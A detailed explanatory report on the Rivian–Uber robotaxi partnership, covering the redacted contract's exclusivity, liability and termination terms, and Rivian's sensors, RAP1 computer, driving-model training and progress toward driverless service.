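| Platform exclusivity | Uber's R2 robotaxis carry passengers only through Uber | Press release | No period given |
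| Sales ban | Rivian may not sell Level 4 R2s to Uber's direct competitors | Master Framework Agreement | Redacted |
| Right of first launch | Uber can start service in a market before Rivian does so with a direct competitor | Master Framework Agreement | Redacted |

### What each restriction covers

In their press release, Rivian and Uber said that the R2 fleet they plan to build together "will be available exclusively through the Uber platform". The statement does not cover every self-driving R2, and no visible contract clause repeats the promise. Uber has little reason to put its own cars on a competitor's app, so the restriction would matter mainly for fleet partners, which might want to earn extra income in quiet hours through Lyft, Uber's main American competitor. A Deployment Plan or purchase agreement could forbid that.

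Under section 3.10 of Rivian's Master Framework Agreement, Rivian may not "intentionally sell" R2s with its Level 4 system to an "Uber Direct Competitor", or authorise anyone else to do so, until an exclusivity period ends. The length of that period is redacted. The ban began at signing, before Rivian had any such cars to sell. If the period were five years, it would end in March 2031, less than three years after a launch in mid-2028.

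The visible wording leaves several gaps, some of which the redacted text may close. It mentions sales but not leases, although other clauses of the contract mention both. It covers the R2 and any other model the companies agree to add, so it does not clearly cover a Level 4 version of Rivian's larger SUV. It doesn't stop Rivian from licensing its driving software to another carmaker.

The ban also binds Rivian's affiliates, but Rivian redacted the end of the definition of "affiliate". The equivalent definition in Rivian's Subscription Agreement excludes the Volkswagen joint venture and two companies that Rivian spun off, Also and Mind Robotics. If the Master Framework Agreement has the same exclusion, the ban does not bind any of the three.

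The right of first launch applies separately in each market. If Uber's head start were 12 months and it launched in Miami on 1 June 2028, Rivian could not launch robotaxis there with Lyft before 1 June 2029. The right protects Uber even without a sale, for example if Rivian still owned the cars and offered rides through Lyft's app.

It is less clear whether Uber could keep competitors out of a city by never launching there. According to Rivian's 8-K, the head start applies once the companies decide to launch in a market, which suggests that Uber cannot reserve a market before that decision. The contract also refers to a "Qualified Market", but the public text does not define the term. Rivian redacted the definition of "Market" too, so "Miami" could mean the city or all of South Florida.

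The sales ban and the right of first launch do not apply under six exceptions, which also remove Uber's pricing protection. Because the exceptions are redacted, outsiders cannot tell how much exclusivity Uber would keep after a missed milestone or a weak launch.

These restrictions bind only Rivian. Apart from section 3.10, the contract leaves both companies free to work with anyone, and each may develop technology similar to the other's. Uber can therefore keep buying Lucid cars, carry passengers in Waymo's cars, or build its own driving system, though its purchase guarantee would still apply. A redacted sentence follows the provision granting this freedom and may limit it.

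### Sales to Lyft, Waymo and private owners

The definition of "Uber Direct Competitor" has two parts. One covers companies "primarily engaged in" a business whose description Rivian redacted, as well as those companies' subsidiaries. Rivian redacted the other part completely.

The ban most clearly applies to Lyft, because Mathews understood it to cover Uber's "direct ride-hailing rivals", and ride-hailing is Lyft's main business. Rivian could still sell Lyft ordinary R2s for human drivers. If those cars had the third-generation hardware and Rivian later enabled Level 4 through a software update, the visible ban might not apply, because Rivian would not be selling Lyft a car at that point.

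Waymo runs robotaxis through its own app and, in Austin, through Uber's. It would probably count as a direct competitor if the business redacted from the definition is ride-hailing, but perhaps not if the definition covers only platforms that connect passengers with other people's cars. Waymo has its own driving system, so it would be more likely to want R2s without Rivian's system, and nothing in the public text prevents Rivian from selling it those cars.

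Rivian can sell self-driving R2s to the public because private buyers are not competitors of Uber. If an owner in Phoenix put one on Lyft's app during working hours, Rivian would still not have sold the car to Lyft. The right of first launch would not clearly apply either, because it covers robotaxis with extra equipment for commercial service. It is less clear that Rivian could arrange with Lyft to enrol thousands of owners, since it would then be helping a competitor launch a service.

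### Rivian's own ride service

Rivian might also compete with Uber directly. The contract defines a "Company Proprietary Service" as a robotaxi, ride-hailing or delivery network that Rivian operates without one of Uber's direct competitors. Rivian redacted the rest of the definition and nearly all of the three clauses that govern such a service. Those clauses could permit it freely, delay it, or limit it to certain cities.

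The right of first launch would not by itself stop Rivian from running its own service, because it restricts only launches with a direct competitor. The press release does not settle whether Rivian may run one, since Rivian could use cars outside Uber's fleet.

### A takeover of either company

The agreement treats a change of control as a transfer. A merger or acquisition does not normally require the other company's consent, but Rivian may not transfer the agreement to an Uber Direct Competitor. Uber could terminate immediately if Lyft bought control of Rivian, but the agreement could continue if Volkswagen did, subject to a redacted termination clause.

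The transfer rule in the public text gives Rivian no equivalent protection if one of its competitors buys Uber. But according to Rivian's 8-K, either company may terminate if one of its direct competitors takes control of the other. Rivian's right to do so is probably in the redacted termination clauses. The public text does not define Rivian's direct competitors, so it is unclear whether Rivian could terminate if Tesla, for example, bought Uber.

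### The division of work

Despite the redactions, definitions and other clauses reveal much of the division.

| Task | Rivian | Uber or a fleet partner |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Develops, updates and corrects it | Pays a recurring fee |
| Permits | Obtains those for the driving system and for making the car | Obtains those for the ride service and keeps the cars legal to operate |
| Safety plan | Writes one for each deployment and carries it out | Probably approves it |
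| On-board operators | May employ them | May employ them |
| Remote operators | No role in the definition | Employs or contracts them |
| Maintenance | Provides parts, warranty service and recall repairs | Runs the service centres |
| Passenger support | Duties depend on the Deployment Plan | Has the main responsibility |
| Fares | No role | Sets them |

Rivian must obtain the approvals its driving system needs in each market, where the law provides them for Level 4, and make sure the cars meet the requirements for sale. Uber must then make sure the cars continue to meet the requirements for operation. A failed software update could therefore put both companies in breach.

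Rivian must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Rivian's Vehicle Production Agreement requires the safety plan and safety case to follow industry standards, but Rivian redacted all six items under that requirement. The contract requires the approval criteria to be "broadly applicable" to all self-driving cars on Uber's platform, so Uber apparently has to approve the plan for each deployment. If so, Uber could not set a stricter test for Rivian alone.

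An on-board operator, who sits in a moving car to monitor or drive it, may work for either company. The definition of a remote operator, who monitors or operates the car from elsewhere, mentions only Uber and its contractors. This is a little surprising, since Rivian knows the driving system best. Rivian may still provide technical help, but the public text does not show how the two teams would work together.

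Uber must support passengers in Rivian's cars at least as well as passengers in its other partners' self-driving cars. The visible text contains no promise that the R2s will get a minimum number of trips or priority over other cars.

Uber must pay extra for any help beyond Rivian's listed duties, and Rivian need not start that work until the two companies agree on a price. The duties are redacted, so it is hard to judge how often Uber would have to pay extra.

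### Who controls the data

A robotaxi produces valuable data about what its sensors detect, where passengers travel and perhaps what happens in the cabin. Rivian redacted the whole section on data sharing, but the rules on security breaches suggest who controls the data. Uber must warn Rivian if an outsider obtains vehicle or sensor data, and Rivian must warn Uber about a breach of passenger, platform or trip data. Companies usually warn whoever controls the data, so Rivian probably controls the records that could improve its driving software, and Uber probably controls those about its customers.

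Neither company may give the other personal data unless a Deployment Plan provides for it, and they must agree on privacy terms before they collect or share any. Because of redactions, it is unclear whether Rivian may train its software on video from Uber's cars, and whether Uber may use that video to develop a competing system.

### The handover from Rivian to Uber

Some duties will start with Rivian and move to Uber. Under the visible text of the contract, the companies choose the transition dates, and Rivian supports Uber while the work changes hands. The contract sets an earliest expected date and a final deadline, but Rivian redacted both. The deadline depends on the "achievement" of something, which could be one of the investment milestones.

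Rivian's list of duties to hand over has two entries and Uber's list of duties to take on has ten, all redacted. One entry can cover several tasks, so Uber may not be taking on more than Rivian gives up. Employing on-board operators could plausibly be one of the duties transferred, since the contract lets either company do it. Both companies may use outside contractors before and after the transfer, but each remains responsible for what its contractors do.

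### If a robotaxi injures a pedestrian

Suppose in 2029 a driverless R2 robotaxi, owned by Uber and serviced by a fleet partner, hits a pedestrian in San Francisco and breaks her leg. The first actions should follow the incident response plan in the San Francisco Deployment Plan.

Rivian would probably file the main government reports. Under the Vehicle Production Agreement, it must submit legally required reports on the manufacture and operation of the robotaxis. Uber handles any other reports about the cars in service. If an authority sent Uber questions about the car, Uber would forward them to Rivian and the two would coordinate a response. The Master Framework Agreement also defines a term for the federal order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles, but its visible clauses never use it. The detailed reporting duties are probably in a redacted passage or an unpublished exhibit.

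Both companies must have insurance before the cars enter service, and each pays for its own. Uber's insurer must be rated at least A- by A.M. Best, an agency that rates insurers, or have an equivalent rating. The companies must also agree on instructions for handling claims. Rivian redacted the clause on the role of Uber's or the fleet partner's insurance, so it is unclear which policy would pay first or how much cover there would be.

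The pedestrian could sue Uber, Rivian, the fleet partner or all three under ordinary injury law. The companies' contract does not bind her, and she could not enforce it. If she won $2 million from Uber alone, the next question would be whether Rivian had to reimburse Uber.

The answer depends on the indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses from an outsider's claim. Uber and Rivian each gave one, but Rivian redacted the events that trigger them. Presumably, Rivian would pay if its software failed to detect the pedestrian, and Uber would pay if the fleet partner had ignored worn brakes. If both faults contributed, the case could become a "Combination Claim", which has its own procedure for sharing control and costs, but Rivian redacted the formula for dividing the $2 million. The contract's limit on damages might also reduce what one company owes the other.

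Uber might need Rivian's sensor records to show that the software was at fault, but the data clauses that would determine its access to them are missing from the public copy. If the investigation found a defect in every R2 robotaxi, Rivian would prepare the notices and arrange the repairs, but the public text does not show who decides on a recall.

The contract cannot make another company bear the damage to Uber's reputation. Mathews points out that earlier partnerships shielded Uber from some of this risk, and that owning the cars exposes it to more. In 2018, one of Uber's own self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's testing there, and the company later closed its Arizona programme.

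### Governance, term and termination

Each company appoints a programme manager for daily work. A steering committee plans launches and reviews production. Each company has two seats on it, so the committee can split evenly. Rivian redacted the number of votes each member has and the sentence that follows, which could contain a tie-break rule. The committee's decisions bind the companies only after both confirm them in writing, and the committee cannot change the contract.

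A dispute goes from the programme managers to the steering committee and then to senior executives. If they fail to settle it, either company can start arbitration under the same rules as for a disputed milestone. Either may go to court sooner for an urgent order, for example to protect trade secrets.

The Master Framework Agreement runs until March 2036 unless one company ends it earlier. Each one-year extension after that needs both companies' written agreement, even though the renewal clause uses the word "automatically".

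Either company may terminate over a serious breach that the other fails to correct within 90 days, or sooner in an emergency. Either may also terminate immediately if the other becomes insolvent, stops paying its debts, disposes of a substantial part of the assets used for the project, makes a forbidden transfer, or breaks its promises on corruption and sanctions. A company entitled to end the Vehicle Production Agreement may also end the Master Framework Agreement, so a manufacturing dispute could end the whole partnership. If a company seriously breaches one Deployment Plan, the other may end only that plan.

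Six other termination clauses are redacted. They probably include the right concerning takeovers by competitors. Others might let Uber leave if Rivian's software falls too far behind, or let Rivian leave if Uber buys too few cars, but the public text confirms neither.

Some terms, including the fee schedule, survive termination so that Uber can keep using the R2s it has already bought. The clause doesn't mention ordinary expiry, which may be a drafting slip, since the fee schedule applies for the life of the Phase 1 cars. Uber would also need software updates to keep the cars in service, but Rivian redacted how long it must provide them.

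## Rivian's sensors, computer and driving software

Uber has to buy robotaxis only if Rivian develops a system that can drive without supervision. Rivian is building that system on its third-generation platform, which has 11 cameras with 65 megapixels in total, five radars, a computer with two RAP1 chips, and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Rivian has no plans to add lidar to the R2s it has already sold, according to Castillo's *Rivian LiDAR and RAP1* (2026).

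Rivian explained most of the design at its event on 11 December 2025. The fullest record is Coconote's machine-generated transcript, *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*. Rivian was promoting its technology, and its engineers gave far more detail about how the system works than about how often it fails.

Suppose an R2 is travelling at 30 mph along a dark street when a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. On a dry road, the car needs roughly 13 metres to stop once it brakes hard. It covers the other seven in about half a second, which is all the time the system has to detect her, choose a response and apply the brakes. Each extra tenth of a second adds another 1.3 metres to the stopping distance.

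### What each sensor measures

Cameras are the only sensors on the car that can read a traffic light or a road sign, because they record colour and brightness. Their images are flat, so the software has to infer distance. Cameras also perform badly in low light, glare and fog. In this scene, the pedestrian may appear as a few dark pixels against a dark van.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to find an object's distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding. Radar works in total darkness and loses little range in fog. The R2 has one forward radar, which produces a rough image, and one radar at each corner. The corner radars give enough detail at short range that Rivian removed the ultrasonic parking sensors.

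However, radar's picture is much coarser than a camera's, and the frequency shift reveals only movement towards or away from the car. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle therefore produces much the same shift as the parked van.

The lidar sends out laser pulses. A pulse that hits the pedestrian 20 metres away returns after about 0.13 millionths of a second, and thousands of these measurements give her shape and position in three dimensions, even in the dark. Vidya Rajagopalan, Rivian's head of electrical hardware, said that modern car lidars measure about five million points a second, 25 times as many as ten years ago. But lidar cannot distinguish a red light from a green one, and fog, heavy rain and spray scatter its pulses. The R2's lidar covers only the area in front of the car.

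James Philbin, who leads Rivian's self-driving work, gave fog as one example of why cameras are not enough, then presented lidar as the sensor that completes the set. Radar would probably help more in thick fog. Lidar's clearest advantage is on a dark night in clean air, as in the pedestrian's case.

### From signals to steering

In older self-driving systems, separate programs identified objects and passed them to a planner that followed rules written by engineers. If the radar software detected an object behind a van and the camera software did not, the system used another rule to choose between the two results.

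Rivian combines the raw signals before it identifies any objects, a method known as early fusion. As Philbin described it, the process has four main steps:

1. A neural network converts every pixel, radar return and lidar return into a set of numbers.
2. It places these numbers in a shared model of the space around the car, so that measurements of the same spot end up together.
3. Other parts of the network use the combined measurements to estimate where the road users are, which space is occupied and where the lanes run.
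4. The network also proposes paths that the car could take through the scene.

The pedestrian might produce a faint shape in the camera image, a weak radar echo and a small cluster of lidar points. Each alone could be too uncertain to justify hard braking, but all three at the same spot could be enough. The proposed paths would then include braking in lane and, if the next lane is empty, perhaps swerving. Software turns the selected path into commands for the steering and brakes.

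Rivian has published little about that last step. InsideEVs' *I Got A Sneak Peek At Rivian's Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving*, based partly on a test ride with one of Rivian's engineers, mentions "some structured guardrails" around the network but doesn't describe them. They could be simple checks, such as whether the car is keeping a minimum distance from people.

Philbin said that a system with several kinds of sensor can match the accuracy of a system with one kind using much less training data, but he gave no figures. Early fusion makes errors harder to trace, because engineers can find a mistake in a written rule by reading it but can't as easily work out why a network gave too little weight to a lidar return. The network must also work when a sensor fails or gets dirty, and Rivian has not shown how well it does.

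### What 1,600 trillion operations per second means

The RAP1 chip runs these networks in the car. It contains a neural network processor, 14 general-purpose cores, eight cores for time-critical work, and circuits that process camera images. Rivian rates each chip at 800 "sparse INT8 TOPS" and the two-chip computer at 1,600. The Next Web attributed all 1,600 to one chip, but Flaherty's *Rivian develops its own silicon for self-driving* and Rivian's engineers both give 800 per chip.

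TOPS means trillion operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying its inputs by learned numbers, called weights, and adding up the results.

INT8 means the chip does this arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values. If the weights run from -1 to 1 and the chip stores them as whole numbers from -127 to 127, a weight of 0.437 becomes 55, which represents about 0.433. Such rounding usually does little harm and saves memory and electricity. The same chip would normally do fewer operations per second with more precise numbers.

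"Sparse" means that the figure includes multiplications by zero, which the chip skips. In the scheme that Nvidia popularised, two of every four weights are zero, which doubles the advertised figure. Rivian has not said which scheme it uses, but if it counts the same way, its computer performs about 800 trillion operations per second on a network without those zeros.

The figure is also a peak. Each chip can read 205 gigabytes a second from main memory, so it reaches 800 trillion operations a second only if it performs about 3,900 of them for every byte it reads. A network that reuses its data less will leave part of the chip idle. Rajagopalan suggested that a better measure is the computer's capacity to process five billion pixels a second. If the 11 cameras ran at 30 frames a second, they would produce about two billion, which would leave room for larger networks.

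Neither number measures driving quality. A fast computer can still make wrong decisions if its network is badly trained. The new computer has four times the peak performance of Rivian's previous one, yet Philbin expects cars with either to have similar capabilities "for the next couple of years", according to answers that a user named "sparked" copied to a Rivian owners' forum. He expects cars with lidar to need less supervision over time.

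The pedestrian's safety depends on how consistently the computer responds, as well as how quickly it can. A computer that usually responds in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 300 could miss the half-second limit once the brakes' delay is added. In its summary of the event, Rivian described the RAP1 as optimised for predictable delays, but it did not publish the delay from sensor to brake.

Rivian gives mainly commercial reasons for designing its own chip. Its programmers could start work almost a year earlier than with a supplier's chip, the design has no circuits meant for other products, and Rivian avoids much of a supplier's profit margin.

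### How the Large Driving Model learns

Rivian trains its driving software with a neural network it calls the Large Driving Model. The model predicts the car's path one small piece at a time, much as the language models behind chatbots predict text, and joins the pieces into a trajectory. Rivian trains it end to end, meaning that one training process adjusts every step from sensor signals to trajectory.

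The model first learns from recordings of people driving, mostly Rivian's customers. According to InsideEVs, Rivian tries to have it copy only good driving. *RAD* (2025), a research paper on training self-driving systems, describes two weaknesses of learning by imitation. First, the model may learn what usually accompanies an action instead of what causes it. In most recordings, a car that is slowing continues to slow, so a model could learn to continue whatever the car was doing a moment ago. It would continue an emergency stop but fail to begin one. Second, recordings contain few examples of rare events.

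Human drivers also break traffic rules. Philbin said the most humanlike trajectory at a stop sign slows almost to a halt and then rolls through, and that "a lot of our Rivian data is kind of like that".

Rivian therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several actions and training makes the better ones more likely. At the stop sign, the model generates several trajectories, and a program scores them against road rules. Auto Connected Car News' *Rivian Autonomy Processor & Driving Coming for $2.5 K* (2025) identifies the method as Group-Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In its standard form, GRPO compares each trajectory with the others in its group:

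adjusted score = (score - group average) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. With invented scores, Philbin's example works out as follows.

| Trajectory | Score | Adjusted score | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls through the stop sign | 0.2 | -1.22 | Less likely |
| Stops too early | 0.6 | 0 | Little change |
| Stops just behind the line | 1.0 | +1.22 | More likely |

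Dividing by the standard deviation can distort training. If three trajectories on an empty road scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, their adjusted scores would also be -1.22, 0 and +1.22. A trivial difference in comfort would count as much as the difference between stopping for a pedestrian and hitting one. *NoRD* (2026), a paper on a driving model trained with little data, found that this bias weakens the signal from scenarios where the results vary widely, and used a modified version of GRPO to reduce it. Rivian has not said whether it made a similar correction.

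The result also depends on the scoring rules. If they penalize every slight risk of contact and barely reward progress, the model may learn to wait at a busy junction far longer than a passenger would tolerate.

The full model is too large to run in the car, so Rivian trains a smaller one to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. Rivian has not published the size of either, but Alpamayo 1.5, a comparable "teacher" model from NVIDIA, has 22 gigabytes of weights. A RAP1 would need more than a tenth of a second just to read those weights from memory once, and the car approaching the pedestrian would travel 1.4 metres in that time.

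Other carmakers face the same constraint. GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* describes a system in development whose large model runs at a lower frequency. Distillation avoids the delay, but a smaller model can lose some of the larger one's ability, and an average test score may not reveal a loss in rare situations. Rivian therefore has to test the smaller model thoroughly, since that is the one that will drive the car.

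### Clips, rare events and simulation

Rivian gets the training data from its customers' cars through what it calls a data flywheel. Software in the cars detects triggers, such as a jaywalking pedestrian, a large animal on the road or a driver taking a different path from the one the model predicted. When a trigger fires, the car saves the sensor data from before and after the event and uploads it. Engineers can send new triggers to the fleet without waiting for a full software update, so if the model performed poorly around people who step out from behind vans, they could start collecting examples almost at once.

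Large models in Rivian's data centre label most of the clips. The company then retrains the driving model and tests it before release.

By October 2026, Rivian was receiving more than 400,000 video clips a day. They come from the outside cameras of Rivian pickups, SUVs and delivery vans whose owners have agreed to share footage, and the company aggregates and anonymises them, according to Castillo's *Rivian Acquires Third Dimension to Build AI Driving Simulations* (2026). Lambert notes in *Rivian buys startup to turn 400,000 daily clips into 3D sims* (2026) that few of the clips show truly rare events. Private owners also seldom pull over on busy streets for strangers, as a robotaxi does all day. Footage from the delivery vans may be more useful for that, since they stop at the kerb constantly.

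Developers usually fit accurate lidars to tens or hundreds of test cars and use the measurements to check the other sensors' readings. Rivian plans to use every lidar-equipped R2 in this way. The Drive reported that the data will also improve the driving models in cars without lidar, back to the second-generation R1 pickup and SUV.

Rivian tests each new version of its driving software in two ways. A simulator runs the complete software through millions of miles of recorded situations. In "apprentice mode", the new version runs in the background of customers' cars, and Rivian compares its choices with those of the driver and the current version. Philbin said apprentice mode extends the test to tens of millions of miles.

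In apprentice mode, the new version of the software never controls the car, so the test cannot show what its decisions would have led to. If it would have braked too late for a pedestrian, the human driver has already braked. The test also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the software's choices.

A simulator can show those consequences if engineers can change the scene realistically. In October 2026, Rivian bought Third Dimension, a 15-person company that converts real camera footage into 3D scenes. Engineers can then move the cameras and road users or change the light and weather, according to *Rivian buys Third Dimension AI to simulate real-world driving scenes* (Dina, 2026). For example, Rivian could take a clip of a pedestrian who stepped out safely in daylight and rerun it on a rainy night with the pedestrian a metre closer to the car.

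Tolga Kart, who co-founded the company and once worked on simulation for Tesla's Autopilot, said that older simulators based on video-game software still look different from real roads. A model that performs well in one may fail on real roads. *RAD* describes similar research that uses reinforcement learning inside 3D reconstructions of real streets, so Rivian may be able to use the scenes for training as well as testing.

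Rivian receives 400,000 clips a day but has not announced how many it will convert, though the headline of Lambert's article could suggest that it will rebuild them all. If a van hid part of the pavement throughout the original clip, the software has to generate that part without any footage of it. Rivian's driving model also needs radar and lidar signals that match each altered scene, but the reports on the purchase describe only camera footage.

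### What a car without a driver needs

In a supervised car, the driver is the backup for nearly everything. A robotaxi needs equipment or remote staff instead.

| Function | Backup in a supervised car | Backup in a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | The driver's foot | A second way to apply the brakes |
| Steering | The driver's hands | A second motor or control circuit |
| Electrical power | The driver can still steer and brake | A separate supply for the computer, steering and brakes |
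| Computing | The driver takes over | A second computer, or part of one, that can finish a safe stop |
| Sensor cleaning | The driver notices dirt and wipes it off | Jets or wipers, or a return to the depot |
| Unusual situations | The driver decides | A remote operator who can advise the car |

Computing is the only one of these that Rivian's December 2025 presentation covered in detail. Some circuits in the RAP1 chip do the same calculation twice and compare the results. The memory can correct certain errors, and the chip tests itself when the car starts and at intervals during the drive. Rivian designed each part to a level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety.

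These measures help the computer detect a fault, but a robotaxi must also keep driving after one. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 300 metres in ten seconds, and it may need more time than that to reach the hard shoulder. The two chips could back each other up if either can stop the car alone. However, they share a circuit board, so a power failure or water leak might disable both. Rivian has not explained what the car does if one chip or the whole board fails.

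The presentation did not describe backup brakes, backup steering, a second power supply or sensor cleaning. Rivian may have designed them already. Its planned "eyes-off" feature for private cars would need some of them, because a driver who is reading needs several seconds to take over. The contracts assign remote help to Uber, but the public text does not show how Uber's operators would communicate with the car.

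The robotaxi could also have different sensors from the private R2. Rivian and Uber's press release described the two-chip computer as part of the "consumer platform" and did not list the robotaxi's equipment. Rivian designed the RAP1 so that more than two can work together, and the contracts provide for additions to each car, the details of which are redacted. According to InsideEVs, Philbin told reporters that R2s with lidar and the new computer will have the hardware they need for Level 4 someday. He was describing Rivian's intention for the platform, and a commercial robotaxi may need more hardware. Rivian could provide some of the missing details at its second Autonomy & AI Day, on 9 December 2026.

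### The dispute over lidar

Rivian's sensor design falls between those of Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, and Tesla, which relies on cameras. The table compares the consumer R2 with Waymo's sixth-generation system, introduced in 2024, and Tesla's Model Y.

| Sensor | Rivian R2, third-generation platform | Waymo, sixth generation | Tesla Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 11 | 13 | 8 |
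| Radars | 5 | 6 | None in use |
| Lidars | 1, facing forward | 4, around the car | None |

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that people drive with their eyes, so a car should need only cameras and a good enough neural network. He also objects to lidar's price and appearance, according to CleanTechnica's *Rivian Has A Different Take On Autonomous Cars* (2025). He has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe when they disagree with its cameras.

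Price is now a much weaker objection to lidar. Lambert reported that a Rivian executive told investors in September that the company now pays "a few hundred dollars" for its lidar. CleanTechnica mentions a reported $100,000 for Waymo's full set of sensors, but Waymo has since reduced the number of sensors to cut costs. Its previous system had 29 cameras and five lidars.

Philbin responded to the argument about sensor disagreement by saying that Rivian's sensors complement each other and "don't fight against each other", because the network learns how to combine them. This is a reasonable answer for common situations, but in rare ones, such as a lidar return from a cloud of steam, the training data may include too few examples for the network to learn which sensor is right. A camera-only car avoids that problem, but it has no other type of sensor to check against when its camera is wrong.

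Waymo argues that several kinds of sensor should cover the same area in every direction. It also gives its cars detailed maps made in advance, which can show a stop sign hidden behind a lorry. Rivian's cars instead build a local map as they drive. Philbin said that prepared maps are expensive to make and hard to maintain, which matters more to a company that wants its private cars to work on millions of miles of road than to a robotaxi service in one city.

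In *Rivian Doesn't Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along* (2026), Castillo, who drives two Rivians, sided with Tesla and argued that cameras have improved so much that Rivian could drop lidar entirely. His experience is relevant to supervised driving but much less relevant to robotaxis. If a camera-only system made one dangerous mistake every million miles, an owner driving 12,000 miles a year would have about a 1% chance of encountering one each year. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would make 500 such mistakes annually.

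Lidar would prevent some of those mistakes, but the R2's lidar covers only the area in front of the car. If a passenger opens a rear door as a cyclist approaches from behind, a car with the private R2's equipment would have to detect the cyclist with cameras and radar alone. Waymo's cars also have lidar coverage behind them.

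## How close Rivian is to driving without supervision

In early December 2026, every car that Rivian had sold still needed a driver to watch the road. Rivian hopes to put a robotaxi into service about two years later. It describes the steps in between as hands-free, point-to-point, eyes-off and driverless. The most useful way to distinguish them is by who must notice a failure and who must then act.

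| Stage | Who notices a failure | Who acts | Rivian's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free (Level 2) | The driver | The driver | Universal Hands-Free |
| Point-to-point (Level 2) | The driver | The driver | Point-to-Point |
| Eyes-off (Level 3) | The car | The driver, after a warning | A planned feature for private cars |
| Driverless (Level 4) | The car | The car | The R2 robotaxi |

Point-to-Point will follow a route from one address to another, including turns, junctions and motorway interchanges. Unlike a robotaxi, it will need a driver, and Rivian's *R2 Autonomy+ Roadmap* specifies "continuous supervision". As with Universal Hands-Free, the driver remains fully responsible and has to see a cyclist and brake if the car starts to turn across the cyclist's path.

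Supervising the system may get harder as it improves. Monotony wears down drivers' attention, and many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund.

### Planned and actual dates

Rivian's first hands-free feature arrived in March 2025 and covered 135,000 miles of motorway, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Rivian launches Enhanced Highway Assist for Gen2 R1 vehicles*. In December 2025, Universal Hands-Free raised that to more than 3.5 million miles of road. It still mainly keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. It does not slow down for traffic lights or stop signs, so the driver has to brake at a red light if no other car is waiting there.

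| Release | Original plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-Ramp to Off-Ramp (motorway interchanges) | 2026 | Apparently absorbed into Point-to-Point |
| Point-to-Point | Late 2026 | Selected owners in December 2026, most others in 2027 |
| R2 with lidar and RAP1 computer | Late 2026 | Employees in late 2026, customers in 2027 |
| Eyes-off driving | A later stage | Absent from the R2 roadmap |
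| R2 robotaxi service | 2028 | Late 2028 |

Rivian advertised On-Ramp to Off-Ramp as a separate feature "coming 2026". Its later R2 roadmap lists interchanges among the things that Point-to-Point will handle.

Whether Point-to-Point is late depends on what counts as a release. Castillo (2026) writes in *Rivian Universal Hands-Free at One Year, Point to Point Next* that Rivian has met every date it promised for the feature. But in August 2025, Stumpf (2025) reported in *Rivian Says Hands-Off Point-To-Point Driving Coming Late 2026* that Rivian planned to make it "available" by late 2026. Most owners would probably not have taken that to mean an invitation-only test in two states.

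The lidar-equipped R2 has also slipped. Rivian promised it for late 2026 and launched the R2 without lidar in June. A few weeks later, someone spotted what looked like a production R2 with lidar near the company's headquarters in Irvine, California, which led Lambert to expect customer deliveries within months. In late September, Chip Newcom, Rivian's vice-president of investor relations, told a conference in New York that customers would have to wait until 2027, but he did not give a month.

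This delay matters for the robotaxi because Rivian wants to use data from customers' lidar-equipped cars to improve its driving software. If customers start receiving those cars in mid-2027, Rivian will have about 18 months to collect data before a launch at the end of 2028, and only a small number of cars will be collecting it at first.

Castillo (2026) reports in *Rivian Point-to-Point “On Track” for Year End, Says Philbin* that Philbin expects Level 4 robotaxis in late 2028. The March 2026 press release gave the date only as "2028". On Philbin's timeline, even a short further delay could push the robotaxis into 2029.

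### What people have seen the cars do

After a year of using Universal Hands-Free every day in Florida, Castillo listed interchanges, road debris, lane closures and shifting lanes among the things it cannot handle. He also reported that it does not move over for emergency vehicles, sometimes slows for curves that are not there, and "freaks out" when a lane gets wider. His list is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes the system makes, but it does not show how often they happen, and Universal Hands-Free is a simpler product than the one the robotaxi needs.

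The Point-to-Point software is more relevant, and journalists rode with an early version in December 2025. InsideEVs' reporter spent about 20 minutes in an R1S that stopped for red lights, turned and changed lanes smoothly. The employee at the wheel had to nudge the accelerator when the car hesitated after a speed bump, at a green light and during a right turn near pedestrians. Some people on other rides experienced hard braking and disengagements, in which the system stops driving or the human takes over.

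Three nudges in 20 minutes is nine an hour, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly have been from about two to 26 an hour. Rivian staged the event, nothing unusual happened on the reporter's route, and the software has had a year of development since. The ride did show that the system could complete an ordinary urban drive, but it also showed a fault that matters more in a robotaxi than in a private car. If a supervised car hesitates at a green light, the driver presses a pedal, whereas a robotaxi may block the junction until its software moves it or a remote operator helps.

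Outsiders should soon have much more evidence of Rivian's progress. The first Point-to-Point testers are owners in California and Florida, where the first two planned robotaxi markets are. Stumpf reports in *Rivian Is Inviting Owners To Beta Test Its New Point-To-Point Assisted Driving* that Rivian chooses them partly by a safety score based on events such as collision warnings. The programme's terms also let Rivian check for drink-driving offences, licence suspensions and at-fault accidents. Testers must use the feature weekly, answer surveys and log problems.

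Lambert (2026) reported in *Rivian limits point-to-point driving to invite-only testers under NDA* that Rivian originally required its invited testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Rivian has since dropped that requirement, so Castillo, one of the testers, can publish his drives. Videos from owners will reveal mistakes that a staged demonstration can avoid, but they won't give a reliable failure rate, because people prefer to post their most impressive and most alarming drives. The testers' crash record will also look better than the public's would, because Rivian picked careful drivers.

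Rivian does not appear to have published how many miles its cars drive between driver interventions. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because a cautious driver might take over ten times on a trip where a relaxed one takes over once, and a motorway trip usually needs fewer interventions than one through central San Francisco.

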